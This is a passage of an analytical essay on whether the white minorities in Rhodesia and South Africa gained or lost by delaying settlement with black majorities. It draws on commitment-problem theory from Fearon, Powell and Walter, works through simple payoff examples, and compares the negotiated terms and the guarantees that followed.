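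Hardline rivals add to this risk. De Klerk recalls that some right-wingers thought whites could keep power indefinitely, some wanted a white homeland, and others wanted to hold out for a white veto in a multiracial government. He says most South Africans would never have accepted any of these. But these right-wingers could vote, and the Conservative Party could accuse a leader who conceded early of giving away what he could have kept.

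A bad outcome does not necessarily settle the argument with opponents of negotiation. Twenty years after white rule ended in Rhodesia, a contributor to The Spectator (2000) called Smith's years of talks "senseless and farcical". He thought Smith should not have negotiated at all, whereas De Klerk thought Smith had negotiated too late. The contributor wanted Smith to have accepted foreign volunteers, relied on the chiefs, and lifted restraints on the army much sooner. This alternative is hard to believe, given Rhodesia's shortage of soldiers and its dependence on South Africa, but many white voters found similar arguments persuasive at the time.

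Holding on also brings benefits that the simple example leaves out. Suppose the prize of 100 is an income of 5 a year for twenty years. By settling today the minority gets 70 per cent of it, or 70. If it rules alone for n years and then settles for 40 per cent of what remains, it gets

5n + 0.4 × (100 − 5n) = 40 + 3n

After five years this comes to 55, so the minority would have done better to settle at once. After ten years it comes to 70, the same as settling today, and beyond that the minority gains by holding on. If fighting and sanctions reduce the total by 1 a year, it becomes 40 + 2n and takes fifteen years to reach 70.

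A minority should therefore settle if it can rule for only a few more years. One that can rule for several decades may have good selfish reasons not to, even if it knows it will get poor terms in the end. For a government in de Klerk's position, with perhaps ten years left, the choice would have depended on how bad those years were going to be for the minority.

The calculation also assumes that everyone in the minority has the same interests. A minister close to retirement can stay in office by delaying a settlement, while younger people will have to live with the worse terms. White Rhodesians who could move to Britain or South Africa had little to lose by waiting, since they could keep their privileges for several more years and leave before the final settlement. Most white South Africans expected to stay, so they had more reason to care about the terms.

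## The view that an early settlement cannot bind a later majority

White South Africans who stayed would have to live under a settlement long after they had lost the power to enforce it. A government that settles while it is strong may get generous promises, but its opponents will then take over the army, the police and parliament, and may be able to break those promises with few consequences. This makes the promises hard to trust when they are made, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

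On this view, the terms a minority negotiates are a poor guide to what it will end up with, and settling early may just mean giving up its weapons sooner.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two states, one gaining power and the other losing it. Each knows the other's strength and motives, and both would rather divide what they dispute than fight over it. The rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if that prevented a war today. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other state will have to give way. The declining state foresees this, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

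Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year and p₂ its chance in every later year. The two states are dividing an income of 1 a year, and a war would cost the declining state c. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now. Fearon shows that the declining state will attack if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In the earlier example, the majority in effect had a 30 per cent chance of winning today and a 60 per cent chance later. If δ is 0.9 and a war costs one year's income, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.01, so the minority attacks. For the minority, fighting at once is worth 60 per cent of the prize, while peace is worth at most 37 per cent.

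Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. It can fear this even if it trusts its rival's good faith, because a stronger rival will have a reason to ask for more, whatever it intended at the start. So even if Mandela was entirely sincere and white officials knew it, the problem remained, because he could not guarantee what an ANC government would want once it no longer needed white cooperation.

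Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same difficulty in preventive wars, coups and long civil wars, and cites Fearon's 1998 work on ethnic conflict as a related case. He shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the surplus the two sides would gain from settling. In the example the surplus is 20, but the majority's outside option rises from 20 to 50, a shift of 30. Once the majority can get 50 by fighting, nobody will believe that it would accept less, so the most it can credibly promise the minority in the long run is also 50. The minority could get 60 by fighting today. (This ignores whatever the minority would enjoy before the shift, which would make settling somewhat more attractive.)

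Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power, such as Powell's example of territory that includes a strategic ridge or river. Fearon had found that if each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the weaker one always narrowly prefers to give way again. A minority could therefore lose nearly everything without ever reaching a point where resistance seemed worthwhile. Powell finds that a sudden jump in power can start a war only if it is fairly large. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, as it would in the example, the other side's chance of winning has to rise by at least 25 percentage points, which handing over an army could easily cause.

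Fearon argues in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that even accepting an offer can be dangerous, because a side that accepts may reveal that it would take a worse deal rather than go back to war. If the other side can then withdraw its offer and make a lower one, both may do better to fight for a long time without making serious proposals. Kissinger had a similar worry when he hid South Africa's agreement from the African presidents in 1976.

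### The example with an unreliable promise

In the earlier example, the minority got 70 by settling today and 40 by settling later. Now suppose that signing also hands over the army, so that if the majority reopens the deal the minority is left with only 20. If the deal lasts with probability d, settling now is worth

70d + 20(1 − d) = 20 + 50d

Settling early is worth more than the 40 from waiting only if d, the chance that the deal lasts, is above 0.4. If ruling in the meantime is worth a further 20, waiting is worth 60, and d has to be above 0.8. A minority that puts d at 0.6 should therefore settle at once if ruling in the meantime is worth nothing extra to it, and should wait if it is worth 20.

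But this comparison overstates the value of waiting because it treats the 40 as certain, when the minority would also give up the army in a later settlement. If the later deal were just as likely to last, and reopening it also left the minority with 20, waiting would be worth 20 + 20d, which is less than 20 + 50d whenever d is above zero. Adding the extra 20 from ruling would raise the value of waiting to 40 + 20d, and settling now would still be better if d were above two thirds. The commitment problem makes both deals worth less, and it is a reason to wait only if later promises are more likely to hold or if the years in power are valuable enough.

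Later promises may well be more likely to hold, because the majority has less to gain by breaking them. An early deal gives the majority 30, so it could gain 50 by reopening the deal and taking 80. A later deal gives it 60, so it could gain only 20 by doing the same.

The majority also has to want an early deal. In the example, it will take 30 now instead of 60 later only if it would lose at least 30 while waiting, or if the minority can credibly threaten to settle the matter by force now. The threat is believable there because the minority would get 60 from a decisive fight and only 40 from waiting. But neither white government could end the resistance with a single decisive fight, so the guerrillas and the ANC had little reason to accept bad terms out of fear of immediate defeat.

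### Walter's study of outside guarantors

The political scientist Barbara Walter thinks the commitment problem is worst in civil wars. States that make peace with each other keep their armies, so each can still defend itself if the other breaks the agreement. The two sides in a civil war have to disband or merge their forces, and for a time neither can enforce the agreement or survive a surprise attack. Disarming in stages does not remove the danger, because each side knows that the other can wait to attack until its opponent is defenceless.

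Walter adds that a plan that is 95 per cent safe may look good on paper and still be unacceptable. Suppose the minority fears that a failed settlement would lead to a massacre, which it values at −600, rather than to a poor deal worth 20. A settlement with a 95 per cent chance of lasting is then worth 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 600, or 36.5. Waiting is worth 40, so the minority would rather wait.

Walter (1997) tested her theory in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* on the 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and met a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides had really bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the peace lasted at least five years. Serious negotiations took place in 17 of the wars, and eight of these ended in a successful settlement. In six of the eight, an outside power had promised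 to protect the two sides while they carried out the agreement, and no settlement with such a guarantee failed.

Walter compares those six wars with the other 35, of which only two ended in a settlement. This comparison overstates the effect, because in 24 of the 35 the two sides never negotiated seriously. Among the wars with serious negotiations, settlements succeeded in all six with a guarantee and in two of the 11 without one, which is still a large difference. The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where leaders could buy the fighters' loyalty and did not have to disarm a hostile army. Military stalemate was a weaker predictor, since only three of five stalemates ended in a settlement.

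With so few cases, the guarantees may not be the only cause of peace. Outside powers may prefer to send troops where the two sides are already close to peace, and Walter accepts that a guarantee cannot end a war that the combatants want to continue. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, points out that the effect of power-sharing is also hard to measure, because governments decide whether to share power partly according to how much violence they expect. The period also matters, since Howard and Stark (2018), in *How Civil Wars End*, report that civil wars in the 1990s usually ended in negotiated settlements, a change they attribute to international norms.

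Rhodesia is one of Walter's six successes, and both sides there cared intensely about who would control the army. In October 1976 Ian Smith told a reporter that white control of the army and police during the transition was a make-or-break issue. In May 1977 Robert Mugabe said he would rather let Smith have every seat in parliament than leave him the army. The Patriotic Front signed the Lancaster House Agreement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of them to the guerrillas' assembly points. Many of these were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia so that the guerrillas could escape if the Rhodesian army attacked. Mugabe later called the troops "really vital".

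The Commonwealth troops did far less for the whites. They were to stay only until the new government was in place, and that was when whites would begin to depend on its promises. Walter points out that a guarantor also needs a continuing interest in enforcing the deal and enough force to do it. Britain had not sent an army to end the rebellion of 1965, so it was unlikely to send one to defend 20 reserved seats. Whites got those seats, control of the air force and, most important in Walter's view, the right to keep British citizenship. Citizenship let them leave if the promises failed, but it did not make the new government keep its promises.

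Walter would also count a settlement as a success even if the new government abolished every white safeguard in its second year, provided this did not restart the war. Her results are good evidence that outside troops help enemies get through disarmament, but not that reserved seats or property rights will survive.

Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, argues that settlements hold when the parties have outside protection during demobilisation and guaranteed places in the first postwar government. South Africa's whites got the guaranteed places, but no foreign army protected either side. The settlement probably went ahead anyway partly because white soldiers and police kept their jobs. In the first years the ANC had more reason than the whites to fear the army. This only postponed the whites' commitment problem, since the officers would eventually retire and an ANC government would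 choose their successors.

### Legal power and actual power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish legal power from actual power. Legal power comes from the constitution and laws, which decide who may vote, hold office or veto a bill. Actual power comes from weapons, money and the ability to organise large numbers of people. A group can have one without the other. Black South Africans had almost no legal power in 1985, but the township revolt showed that they had a good deal of actual power.

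Acemoglu and Robinson use this distinction to explain why rulers extend the vote. A revolt gives poor people actual power, but they may not be able to sustain it. If the rulers promise to share more of the country's wealth, people know that the promise may not last after the revolt ends. The vote is a more credible concession because it gives poor people legal power that they will still have in quieter years.

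White Rhodesians and South Africans had the opposite problem. They were giving up the army and their monopoly on the vote, and wanted new legal power in the form of reserved seats, vetoes and property clauses. But a blocking minority is of little use if the government can ignore the constitution without consequence. After the handover, whites would need some other actual power to make the government respect the rules.

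### Guarantees that are expensive to break

The main reply to the commitment problem is that whites still had leverage over a majority government through their businesses, farms and skills. If the new government drove them out or confiscated their property, it would lose tax revenue and black workers would lose jobs. Political scientists call an agreement self-enforcing if each side keeps it because it would be worse off breaking it, even when no court or foreign army can enforce the agreement.

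The example shows how large these losses have to be. If the majority reopens the deal, the minority keeps 20. Suppose that doing so also costs the majority C in lost investment and skills. A deal that gives the minority a share S will last only if

S − 20 ≤ C

An early deal at 70 therefore lasts only if the majority would lose at least 50 by breaking it, while a later deal at 40 requires a loss of only 20. If C is 30, the most the minority can keep in the long run is 50, however strong it was when it signed. That is much less than 70 but still more than the 40 it would get by waiting. The commitment problem thus limits the gain from settling early but does not necessarily eliminate it. A minority in this position should worry less about negotiating a larger share than about keeping C high.

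Inman and Rubinfeld (2008), in *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition*, ask how South Africa's majority could credibly promise not to exploit the old elite. They think the country's federal structure provided an answer. In their model, the majority controls the national government, which sets taxes, while provinces run by the elite deliver the services that poorer people depend on. If the government taxed the elite as heavily as it could, those provinces could respond with worse services. Their later article, *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa*, calls this a "hostage game" because each side holds something the other wants.

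Inman and Rubinfeld tested the model with figures for the South African economy at the time of the transition and found that a stable bargain was possible under plausible assumptions. Its stability depends on the majority's patience. For example, a government might gain 10 units at once by breaking the bargain but lose 3 in every later year. It would keep the bargain if it cared about the next twenty years, but break it if it looked only two or three years ahead. They thought the bargain had become less secure under Jacob Zuma, the populist who became president in 2009.

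Inman and Rubinfeld also say that the average members of both the elite and the majority were better off than they might have been under continued apartheid. That is easy to believe, but federalism may not be the reason, because the model requires provinces run by the elite, and in 1994 the National Party won only one of the nine.

Other kinds of protection do not depend on provincial elections. Investors can withhold money from a government that seizes property, and foreign governments can cut aid or trade. These reactions can also make the courts more effective, since ignoring a judgment may frighten investors with no stake in the case. But they protect people only while the government needs what it would lose. A mine cannot move abroad, so its owner's best protection is usually the money he has not yet invested. Skills protect their owners less as other people acquire them.

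The threat of emigration may restrain a government that needs doctors and engineers, but people who leave take their skills with them, and those who remain have less leverage. Uys (2009) reports in *The ANC and the Afrikaners* that Hermann Giliomee estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of Afrikaners had emigrated since the early 1990s.

A government may accept such losses to get something it wants more, as the ANC did with the civil service. According to Giliomee, 117,000 white civil servants left between 1998 and 2002 with compensation for going early, and the loss of skills seriously damaged the government's ability to deliver services. The ANC was willing to accept this damage to have a public service that was mostly black and loyal to it. White skills and bargaining power still earned the officials compensation when they lost their posts.

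Fearon suggests another remedy, in which the rising side limits its own future strength so that the declining side has less reason to fight. The ANC did something like this when it agreed to keep white soldiers and officials in their jobs. This made its own government harder to run at first, but in return the ANC got an election it expected to win.

### The dispute over the ANC's intentions

Some former National Party leaders and their associates believe that the ANC never meant the settlement to be permanent. Dave Steward, the director of F.W. de Klerk's foundation, wrote that the ANC saw 1994 as a "beachhead" in a continuing "national democratic revolution" and thought it could drop constitutional compromises as soon as the balance of power allowed. He asked whether Niël Barnard's intelligence service had known this before 1994 and, if so, why it had not kept warning the government's negotiators.

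Giliomee gives a less conspiratorial account. He says that the ANC had set out the national democratic revolution in policy documents that National Party negotiators had not studied. The first stage was to take control of the political and economic system, and the second was socialism. On this account, the whites had failed to read the ANC's plans rather than been deceived about them. Uys also reports Giliomee's view that Thabo Mbeki, Mandela's successor, "postponed the introduction of socialism indefinitely", so the part of the plan that whites had feared most had not happened by 2009.

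De Klerk and Pik Botha complained mainly about jobs. In 2005 they told Mbeki that the National Party would not have signed the 1996 constitution if it had known what employment laws would follow. The ANC had applied the principle that jobs should reflect each racial group's share of the population, first in the public service and then in private companies. De Klerk said the black majority was now dictating policy to the minorities in ways that hurt their core interests.

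The ANC answered that a democratic majority may revise such bargains. Its secretary-general, Gwede Mantashe, said in August 2009 that the word "minorities" did not exist in the party's vocabulary. If the country consists only of citizens with equal rights, no racial group has a separate bargain that later voters must honour. The ANC could add that whites held most of the good jobs because earlier laws had kept black people out of them, and that the constitution expressly allows measures to help people disadvantaged by discrimination.

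The ANC passed the employment laws under the constitution that both sides had accepted, which is a strong answer to the charge that it broke the settlement. It is less reassuring to a minority wondering whether it can rely on a promise. Whites had agreed to general wording, and the majority would decide what laws to pass under it. Giliomee says the ANC's negotiators had offered only "bland, non-binding assurances" on minority rights. A blocking minority would not have helped either, since it can stop changes to the constitution but not ordinary laws.

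Steward's question about intelligence matters less than he implies. If Fearon is right, a stronger ANC would have had reason to ask for more even if its leaders had intended in 1994 to change nothing. Reading the documents could have helped the National Party demand more precise wording on employment, but only if the party made the demand early. By 1996 Mandela had been president for two years and commanded the army, so the National Party could have refused to sign but had no alternative government to offer.

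## Whether waiting worsened the terms

Between 1966 and 1979 white Rhodesia's leaders considered seven sets of terms, so we can check whether the terms got worse as the whites grew weaker. South Africa's National Party agreed to only one settlement, but it began the talks with clear demands, which we can compare with what it got.

### Seven proposals for Rhodesia

In December 1966, aboard HMS *Tiger* off Gibraltar, Harold Wilson made Ian Smith Britain's first detailed offer since UDI. The two met again on HMS *Fearless* in October 1968. Britain's new Conservative government signed an agreement with Smith in November 1971. By 1976 the United States was involved too, and no settlement could end the war without the guerrillas' consent.

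| Proposal | Time to majority rule | White seats or veto | Army and police | Why it failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tiger*, 1966 | No date | 17 of 67 seats reserved, most others white at first; permanent veto | Under the Queen's governor for about four months | Smith's government would not hand over control |
| *Fearless*, 1968 | No date | Much as on *Tiger* | Left largely with Smith's government | The two sides disagreed about appeals to a British court |
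| Anglo-Rhodesian proposals, 1971 | No date; probably the next century | 50 of 66 seats at first | Smith's government | Africans rejected it |
| Kissinger, 1976 | Two years | Half of an interim Council of State | White ministers during the transition, in Smith's version | The guerrillas and their backers rejected white control of the forces |
| Anglo-American plan, 1977 | During 1978 | Some seats for minorities | British commissioner and a UN force; new army based on the guerrillas | Smith rejected it, and the Patriotic Front objected to parts of it |
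| Internal settlement, 1978 | End of 1978, later put back to 1979 | 28 of 100 seats; veto for ten years | White commanders stayed | The war went on and no country recognised the new state |
| Lancaster House, 1979 | Election in February 1980 | 20 of 100 seats for seven years | British governor, then the elected government | It held, because the Patriotic Front had signed |

The terms offered to white Rhodesians aboard HMS *Tiger* were very favourable to them. *Rhodesia Rides A Tiger* (Cockram, 1966) reprints the terms, which divided the 67 seats in the lower house into three groups. Voters on the "A" roll, who had to meet income, property or education tests and were nearly all white, would elect 33 members. The "B" roll, open to every African over 30, would elect 17, and the last 17 seats would be reserved for Europeans. To reach a majority of 34, black candidates would have had to win all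 17 "B" roll seats and 17 of the 33 "A" roll seats. A white government would have run the schools that helped Africans to qualify for the "A" roll.

Whites would have kept a veto even after losing their majority. Changing the most important clauses of the constitution required three-quarters of all members of the lower house and the 26-member senate, or 70 votes out of 93, so any 24 members could block a change. Europeans were sure of 29 votes, 17 in the lower house and 12 in the senate. Africans had 25 elected members, just enough to stop a white government from rewriting the rules to keep them out.

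Smith had wanted more. Herbert Bowden, the minister who negotiated with him, told the British parliament that Smith had asked for what Smith called a "braking mechanism", which would let his government add white seats as black candidates won "A" roll ones (Hansard, 1966). Smith dropped the request on the ship, but raised it again just before he left.

Smith's cabinet objected mainly to the arrangements for the four months before the new constitution took effect. Smith would have stayed on as prime minister, with about six of his colleagues and five ministers from outside his party. But the governor would have controlled the army and the police, advised by a council of five Rhodesians and one British official.

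### Better offers until 1971, worse ones afterwards

Bowden told parliament that no British government could have offered Smith more "short of a complete sell-out". Britain had warned that if Smith refused, it would withdraw its earlier proposals and never again support independence before majority rule. But it offered independence before majority rule twice more within five years, on terms that suited the whites better.

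In 1967 Smith was already asking for better terms. According to Hansard (1967), he wanted fewer "B" roll seats and no right to appeal to judges against changes to the most protected clauses. He also wanted to abolish cross-voting, which gave voters on each roll some influence over the other roll's seats. In the talks on *Fearless*, Britain dropped its demand that the governor take over the forces first. The talks failed mainly because Wilson insisted on appeals to the Privy Council, a British court.

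The 1971 agreement was better still for the whites. It started from the 1969 constitution. Africans would gain seats gradually as more of them met a high income or property test. A few more seats, which might produce a black majority, would be added only when the two races had equal numbers.

Britain had little leverage to resist. It would not use force, and sanctions had not brought Smith down. In an October 1968 debate recorded in Hansard's *Southern Rhodesia*, one speaker pointed out that Britain had never controlled a soldier or policeman in the colony. Britain could offer legal independence, and it asked for less in return as its hopes of winning faded. A white Rhodesian looking back in 1971 could reasonably have concluded that refusing had won better terms.

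The terms improved for five years and then worsened sharply. In 1971 white voters could expect to keep power for decades, but by September 1976 Smith had publicly accepted majority rule within two years. In between, the guerrilla war had begun in earnest and Portugal had left Mozambique, events that few people in Salisbury, Rhodesia's capital, had foreseen.

After 1976 the terms for white Rhodesians moved in both directions. The Anglo-American plan was harsher than Kissinger's because it would have built the new army mainly from guerrilla forces. The internal settlement, which Smith negotiated with black leaders who had no significant army, was much more favorable to whites.

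The Lancaster House terms were worse for whites than the internal settlement but in some ways better than the 1977 plan. The Rhodesian army stayed intact until after the election and then merged with the guerrilla armies. White voters also chose their own 20 members of parliament. On their own, these members could not block most constitutional changes, which needed 70 votes, because black members held 80 seats. They could block only changes to the white seats, for seven years, and to the bill of rights, for ten, because those needed every vote in the house.

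Rhodesia's whites got somewhat better formal terms in 1979 by refusing those offered in 1977. The improvement hardly seems worth the delay, since those two years brought some of the worst fighting of the war and many more whites left the country.

Delay also changed whom the whites had to deal with. In July 1976 Kissinger still expected Smith to hand power to Joshua Nkomo, with Britain back in Rhodesia for two years, some land redistributed and the whites staying on. Scarnecchia found this plan in notes by George Bush, then director of the CIA. But in May the Tanzanian president, Julius Nyerere, had warned Britain that this was the last chance for leaders like Nkomo and Muzorewa before younger men from the guerrilla camps replaced them. Nkomo admitted that summer that Robert Mugabe was likely to be the country's first leader if things went on as they were. An agreement in 1974 or 1975 would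 probably have brought in a leader whites feared less than Mugabe.

### Whether the early offers were ever available

The table overstates how much waiting worsened the terms, because it includes proposals that Britain could not have delivered by itself. Since before UDI, Britain had required that any terms for independence be acceptable to "the people of Rhodesia as a whole". Africans were about 95 per cent of those people, and none of their leaders had taken part in the talks on *Tiger* or *Fearless* or signed the 1971 agreement.

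Britain first consulted Rhodesia's Africans about the terms in 1972. A commission under Lord Pearce, a retired judge, held meetings around the country from January to March and reported in May. Bishop Abel Muzorewa led a new movement that campaigned against the terms. The commission found that most whites accepted the terms and most Africans rejected them, more because they distrusted Smith's government than because of particular clauses. Britain dropped the agreement and kept its sanctions.

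Bowden argued in 1966 that nobody could fairly test opinion while Smith was in power. He asked whether detainees would speak freely in front of their warders, and called such a test a "mockery". Pearce's commission worked under almost the same conditions, and Africans still rejected the proposed terms. If the conditions distorted the result, they probably made African support for the terms look higher than it was.

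We cannot be sure that Africans would also have rejected the *Tiger* terms. These offered them more, including a vote on the "B" roll for everyone over 30 and enough elected members to block changes. In 1966 the war had hardly started and fewer people had given up on a constitutional route. But the main nationalist leaders wanted one man, one vote, and many were in detention. Most of the Commonwealth's leaders wanted a referendum of all adults, so Britain would have found it difficult to accept a vague or partial yes.

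The order of events helps to explain why Smith refused in 1966 and signed in 1971. Suppose he put the value of carrying on as he was at 60 and the value of an accepted settlement at 80. On *Tiger*, he had to give up the army before the test of opinion. If Africans then said no, he might be left with 30. With a chance p that they would say yes, signing was worth

80p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 50p

which is more than 60 only if p is above 0.6. In 1971 he kept the army during the test, so a no would return him to 60. Signing was then worth 60 + 20p, and he gained from trying however small the chance was.

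Smith had told Wilson and Bowden that he "would have no alternative" to declaring independence a second time if the test on *Tiger*'s terms went against him. The 1966 offer therefore looks even less like a settlement that the whites threw away, because they might have signed it, lost the test and been back in rebellion within months.

Britain could have delivered recognition and an end to sanctions if Africans had agreed. That was valuable, and white Rhodesians never had it again on similar terms. But a lasting settlement also had to satisfy the people who could take up arms against it, and only the 1979 terms did.

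### What the whites gained by holding on

Smith's supporters could also reply that they had ruled for 13 more years. In the earlier example, settling at once was worth 70. Holding on for 13 of the 20 years would be worth 79 if fighting and sanctions did the minority no harm, and 66 if they reduced its total by 1 a year.

For white Rhodesians, the years of waiting were comfortable until about 1974 and much harder after 1975. Judged only by their own interests, the best time to settle was probably between 1971 and 1974. They tried to settle in 1971 but failed because they offered the majority too little, and after Pearce's report they did not offer much more until they were forced to.

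A better offer in 1972 might have been worth making. White Rhodesians would have given up decades of rule that looked secure at the time, in exchange for a deal with African leaders who were still willing to bargain over seats and dates. Nobody knows what those leaders would have accepted. But white rule lasted only eight more years, so conceding majority rule in ten would have kept whites in power two years longer, provided the timetable held.

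### What the National Party wanted and what it got

F.W. de Klerk thought he was avoiding Smith's mistake. In March 1990 he told a meeting at the offices of *Die Burger*, an Afrikaans newspaper, that his party had not waited for the balance of power to turn against it and that "the initiative is in our hands."

Giliomee describes what the party then asked for. Setting its aims beside the two constitutions that followed shows how far it fell short.

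| Issue | National Party's opening aim | Interim constitution, 1993 | Final constitution, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the constitution | The negotiating parties, over a long period and without an election | An elected assembly, within principles agreed beforehand | The elected assembly adopted it |
| Executive | Permanent power-sharing, with a rotating presidency | Unity government for five years; the president had the final say | Majority government |
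| National and regional power | Federal system | Provinces with limited powers | Largely unitary state, with provinces |
| Afrikaans | Equal standing with English, and its own schools | One of eleven official languages | No absolute right to single-language schools |
| Economy | Free market and property rights | Property rights protected | Property rights protected |

The National Party did well on the economy but badly on nearly everything else. Even its success on property weakened it politically, because once the ANC had backed away from nationalising industry, the party could no longer claim that business needed it in the government.

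De Klerk still hoped that votes would give him influence. He expected his party to win 30 to 35 per cent in the election of April 1994, but it won 20. Adopting the final constitution required two-thirds of the assembly, so a party with more than a third of the seats could have blocked it. The ANC won 62 per cent, which was short of two-thirds but more than the 60 per cent that the interim constitution required in a referendum if the assembly deadlocked.

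When the cabinet met to approve the final deal, Giliomee reports, one minister shouted at de Klerk that he had given South Africa away.

### The Record of Understanding

Giliomee does not think de Klerk had to accept these terms. He argues that the government was in a strong position when the talks began and lost it as they went on, above all in mid-1992. That June, after attackers killed dozens of people in the Boipatong township, the ANC broke off negotiations and organised two months of strikes and marches. De Klerk feared that a crackdown would stop other countries from lifting their remaining sanctions and that a long break in the talks would wreck the economy. He resumed talks without setting conditions, but Giliomee thinks he should have waited out the protests to see how determined the ANC was.

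The South African Government and the ANC settled the terms for resuming negotiations in the *Record of Understanding* (1992), which de Klerk and Nelson Mandela agreed on 26 September. It provided that an elected assembly would write the constitution, "bound only by agreed constitutional principles". This was the ANC's position, and it meant the party with the most votes would have the most say over the final text.

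The government also promised to release the remaining political prisoners by 15 November, ban the carrying of dangerous weapons in public within weeks, and fence and police hostels linked to the violence. The ANC promised to recommend that talks resume and to consult its supporters about the protests. On paper, the government seems to have conceded more than the ANC, which supports Giliomee's argument.

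The agreement also damaged the government's relations with a possible ally. Many of the hostels housed supporters of Mangosuthu Buthelezi's Inkatha Freedom Party, and its members often carried traditional weapons. South African History Online records that Buthelezi had complained since early August that the government was going soft on the ANC, and had threatened to leave the multi-party talks if others shut him out. On 20 August the government had agreed with his party and the liberal Democratic Party to restart negotiations without the ANC if necessary, but five weeks later it made a deal with the ANC alone.

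De Klerk's concessions can be defended. In the same document, the ANC agreed to a unity government, enforceable rights, regional government and special majorities for the assembly's decisions. The National Party would also help negotiate the principles binding the assembly before anyone voted. Mandela had treated majority rule as non-negotiable since his talks in prison. If he meant it, permanent power-sharing had never been on offer, and in 1992 de Klerk gave up a demand he could not have won.

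Politicsweb's *FW de Klerk, the NDR and the Constitution* reports that Giliomee sees the Record of Understanding as the start of a "raft of concessions" that left the government weaker. Steward, of de Klerk's foundation, disputes Giliomee's account, and according to the article, he is right in many respects.

Niël Barnard gives Giliomee some support. According to News24, he believes that P.W. Botha would have proposed governing jointly with Mandela for ten years, and that Mandela might well have agreed. Ten years would have been twice as long as the unity government that de Klerk obtained. But Barnard is guessing, since nobody asked either man, and he admired Botha.

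Giliomee is persuasive that the government's bargaining position weakened, but not about how much de Klerk could have won. Several of the government's advantages in 1990 were gone by late 1992. White voters had approved the talks in the March referendum, so de Klerk could no longer argue convincingly that they would throw him out if he conceded too much. Officials, soldiers and businessmen were beginning to get assurances directly from the ANC and needed the National Party less to speak for them. With the Cold War over, the United States had no reason to back the party. An American official said during the talks that minorities were entitled to safeguards but not to a veto.

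De Klerk opened the talks in February 1990 but agreed the main terms only in November 1993, when his side was weaker. He still had the army, but using it would have lost him the foreign goodwill and investment he wanted from a settlement. A minority whose strength falls quickly once talks begin needs to settle the most important terms early or keep some leverage that the talks do not destroy.

### How long the guarantees lasted

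| Guarantee | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe: 20 white seats | Seven years | Parliament abolished them in 1987, after seven |
| Zimbabwe: prompt and full payment for land | Ten years | The government changed the constitution in 1990, after ten; mass seizures began in 2000 |
| South Africa: places in a unity government | Five years | The National Party left in 1996, after two |
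| South Africa: jobs for white officials | The transition | Broadly kept; many later left with compensation |
| South Africa: property clause | No end date | Survived an attempt to weaken it in 2021 |

Mugabe's government kept the two Zimbabwean guarantees for as long as the agreement required and removed them almost immediately afterwards. White farmers who had hoped for permanent protection were guaranteed only ten years, but most kept their land for twenty because the government needed their exports and could afford to buy only some of their farms. The seizures came after Mugabe lost a referendum and faced a strong new opposition party.

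South Africa's property clause has lasted much longer. In 2021 the ANC failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the clause to let the state take some land without paying. A law signed in 2025 still allows such takings in certain cases, so owners have less protection than the clause's survival suggests.

Timing explains at most part of the difference in terms. White South Africans settled when they were much stronger than white Rhodesians, and they kept more of their wealth, and for longer. But white Rhodesians, who were desperate by 1979, got a fifth of the seats in parliament reserved for less than a twentieth of the population, while white South Africans got no reserved seats.

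One reason, according to Giliomee, is that the National Party wanted to show that it had broken with apartheid, and it could hardly do that while demanding a veto for whites. It opened its membership to everyone, and half of its voters in 1994 were not white. It therefore asked for power-sharing between parties, which the ANC could treat as an ordinary political demand and refuse. In Rhodesia, Britain chaired the conference. It had promised the whites some representation and could press the Patriotic Front to accept it. The front could agree because 80 seats were enough to govern.

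### Other reasons the outcomes differed

The two minorities differed in much more than when they reached a settlement. Whites were about 13 per cent of South Africa's people and 4 per cent of Rhodesia's. A larger minority is harder to replace in offices, hospitals and workshops, so a mass departure of whites would have done more damage in South Africa under an ANC government than in Zimbabwe.

White South Africans also owned most of an economy far bigger than Rhodesia's, and its need for foreign investment protected white property whatever the terms of the constitution. That need would have given them some protection even if they had settled five years earlier or later. In Zimbabwe the most valuable white property was farmland, which the government could give to its supporters with fewer immediate objections from abroad.

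The terms also depended on the majority's leaders. *Thabo Mbeki and the Afrikaners, 1986-2004* (Brits, 2008) describes how Mbeki spent years meeting influential Afrikaners. He had come to believe that they would listen to someone who understood their deepest fears. At a meeting near London in 1988, he let them describe what they dreaded about a black government and answered them calmly. ANC leaders had already assured businessmen in 1985 that they did not want to nationalise industry. Mandela then similarly reassured a much wider public.

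Minorities have to judge leaders before they hold power. In July 1976 Mugabe told Charles de Chassiron, a British diplomat in Mozambique, that as a Catholic he did not want a long guerrilla war. Scarnecchia records that de Chassiron found him likeable and "rather mild and modest", an impression that would not have helped much in judging him. Circumstances also shape leaders, and may explain part of the contrast between Mugabe and these men. Mugabe spent the three years after that meeting competing for the loyalty of an army at war, while Mandela spent his last years in prison talking to officials.

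De Klerk could point to Rhodesia when he argued against delay, so the first settlement helped to bring about the second. By 1990 Zimbabwe had been independent for ten years. It had abolished the seats reserved for whites as soon as it was allowed to, which was a warning that such seats might not last, but most white farmers were still on their land, which was reassuring. If land seizures had begun in 1985 instead of 2000, de Klerk might have found it much harder to win his referendum.

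### What two cases can show

We cannot tell how much of the contrast came from timing, because we have only two countries to compare and they differed in at least four large ways. South Africa's property clause may have lasted because de Klerk negotiated early, because white South Africans were numerous and rich, or because Mandela led the ANC. Each explanation predicts the same result, and no third country differs from either of these two in only one respect.

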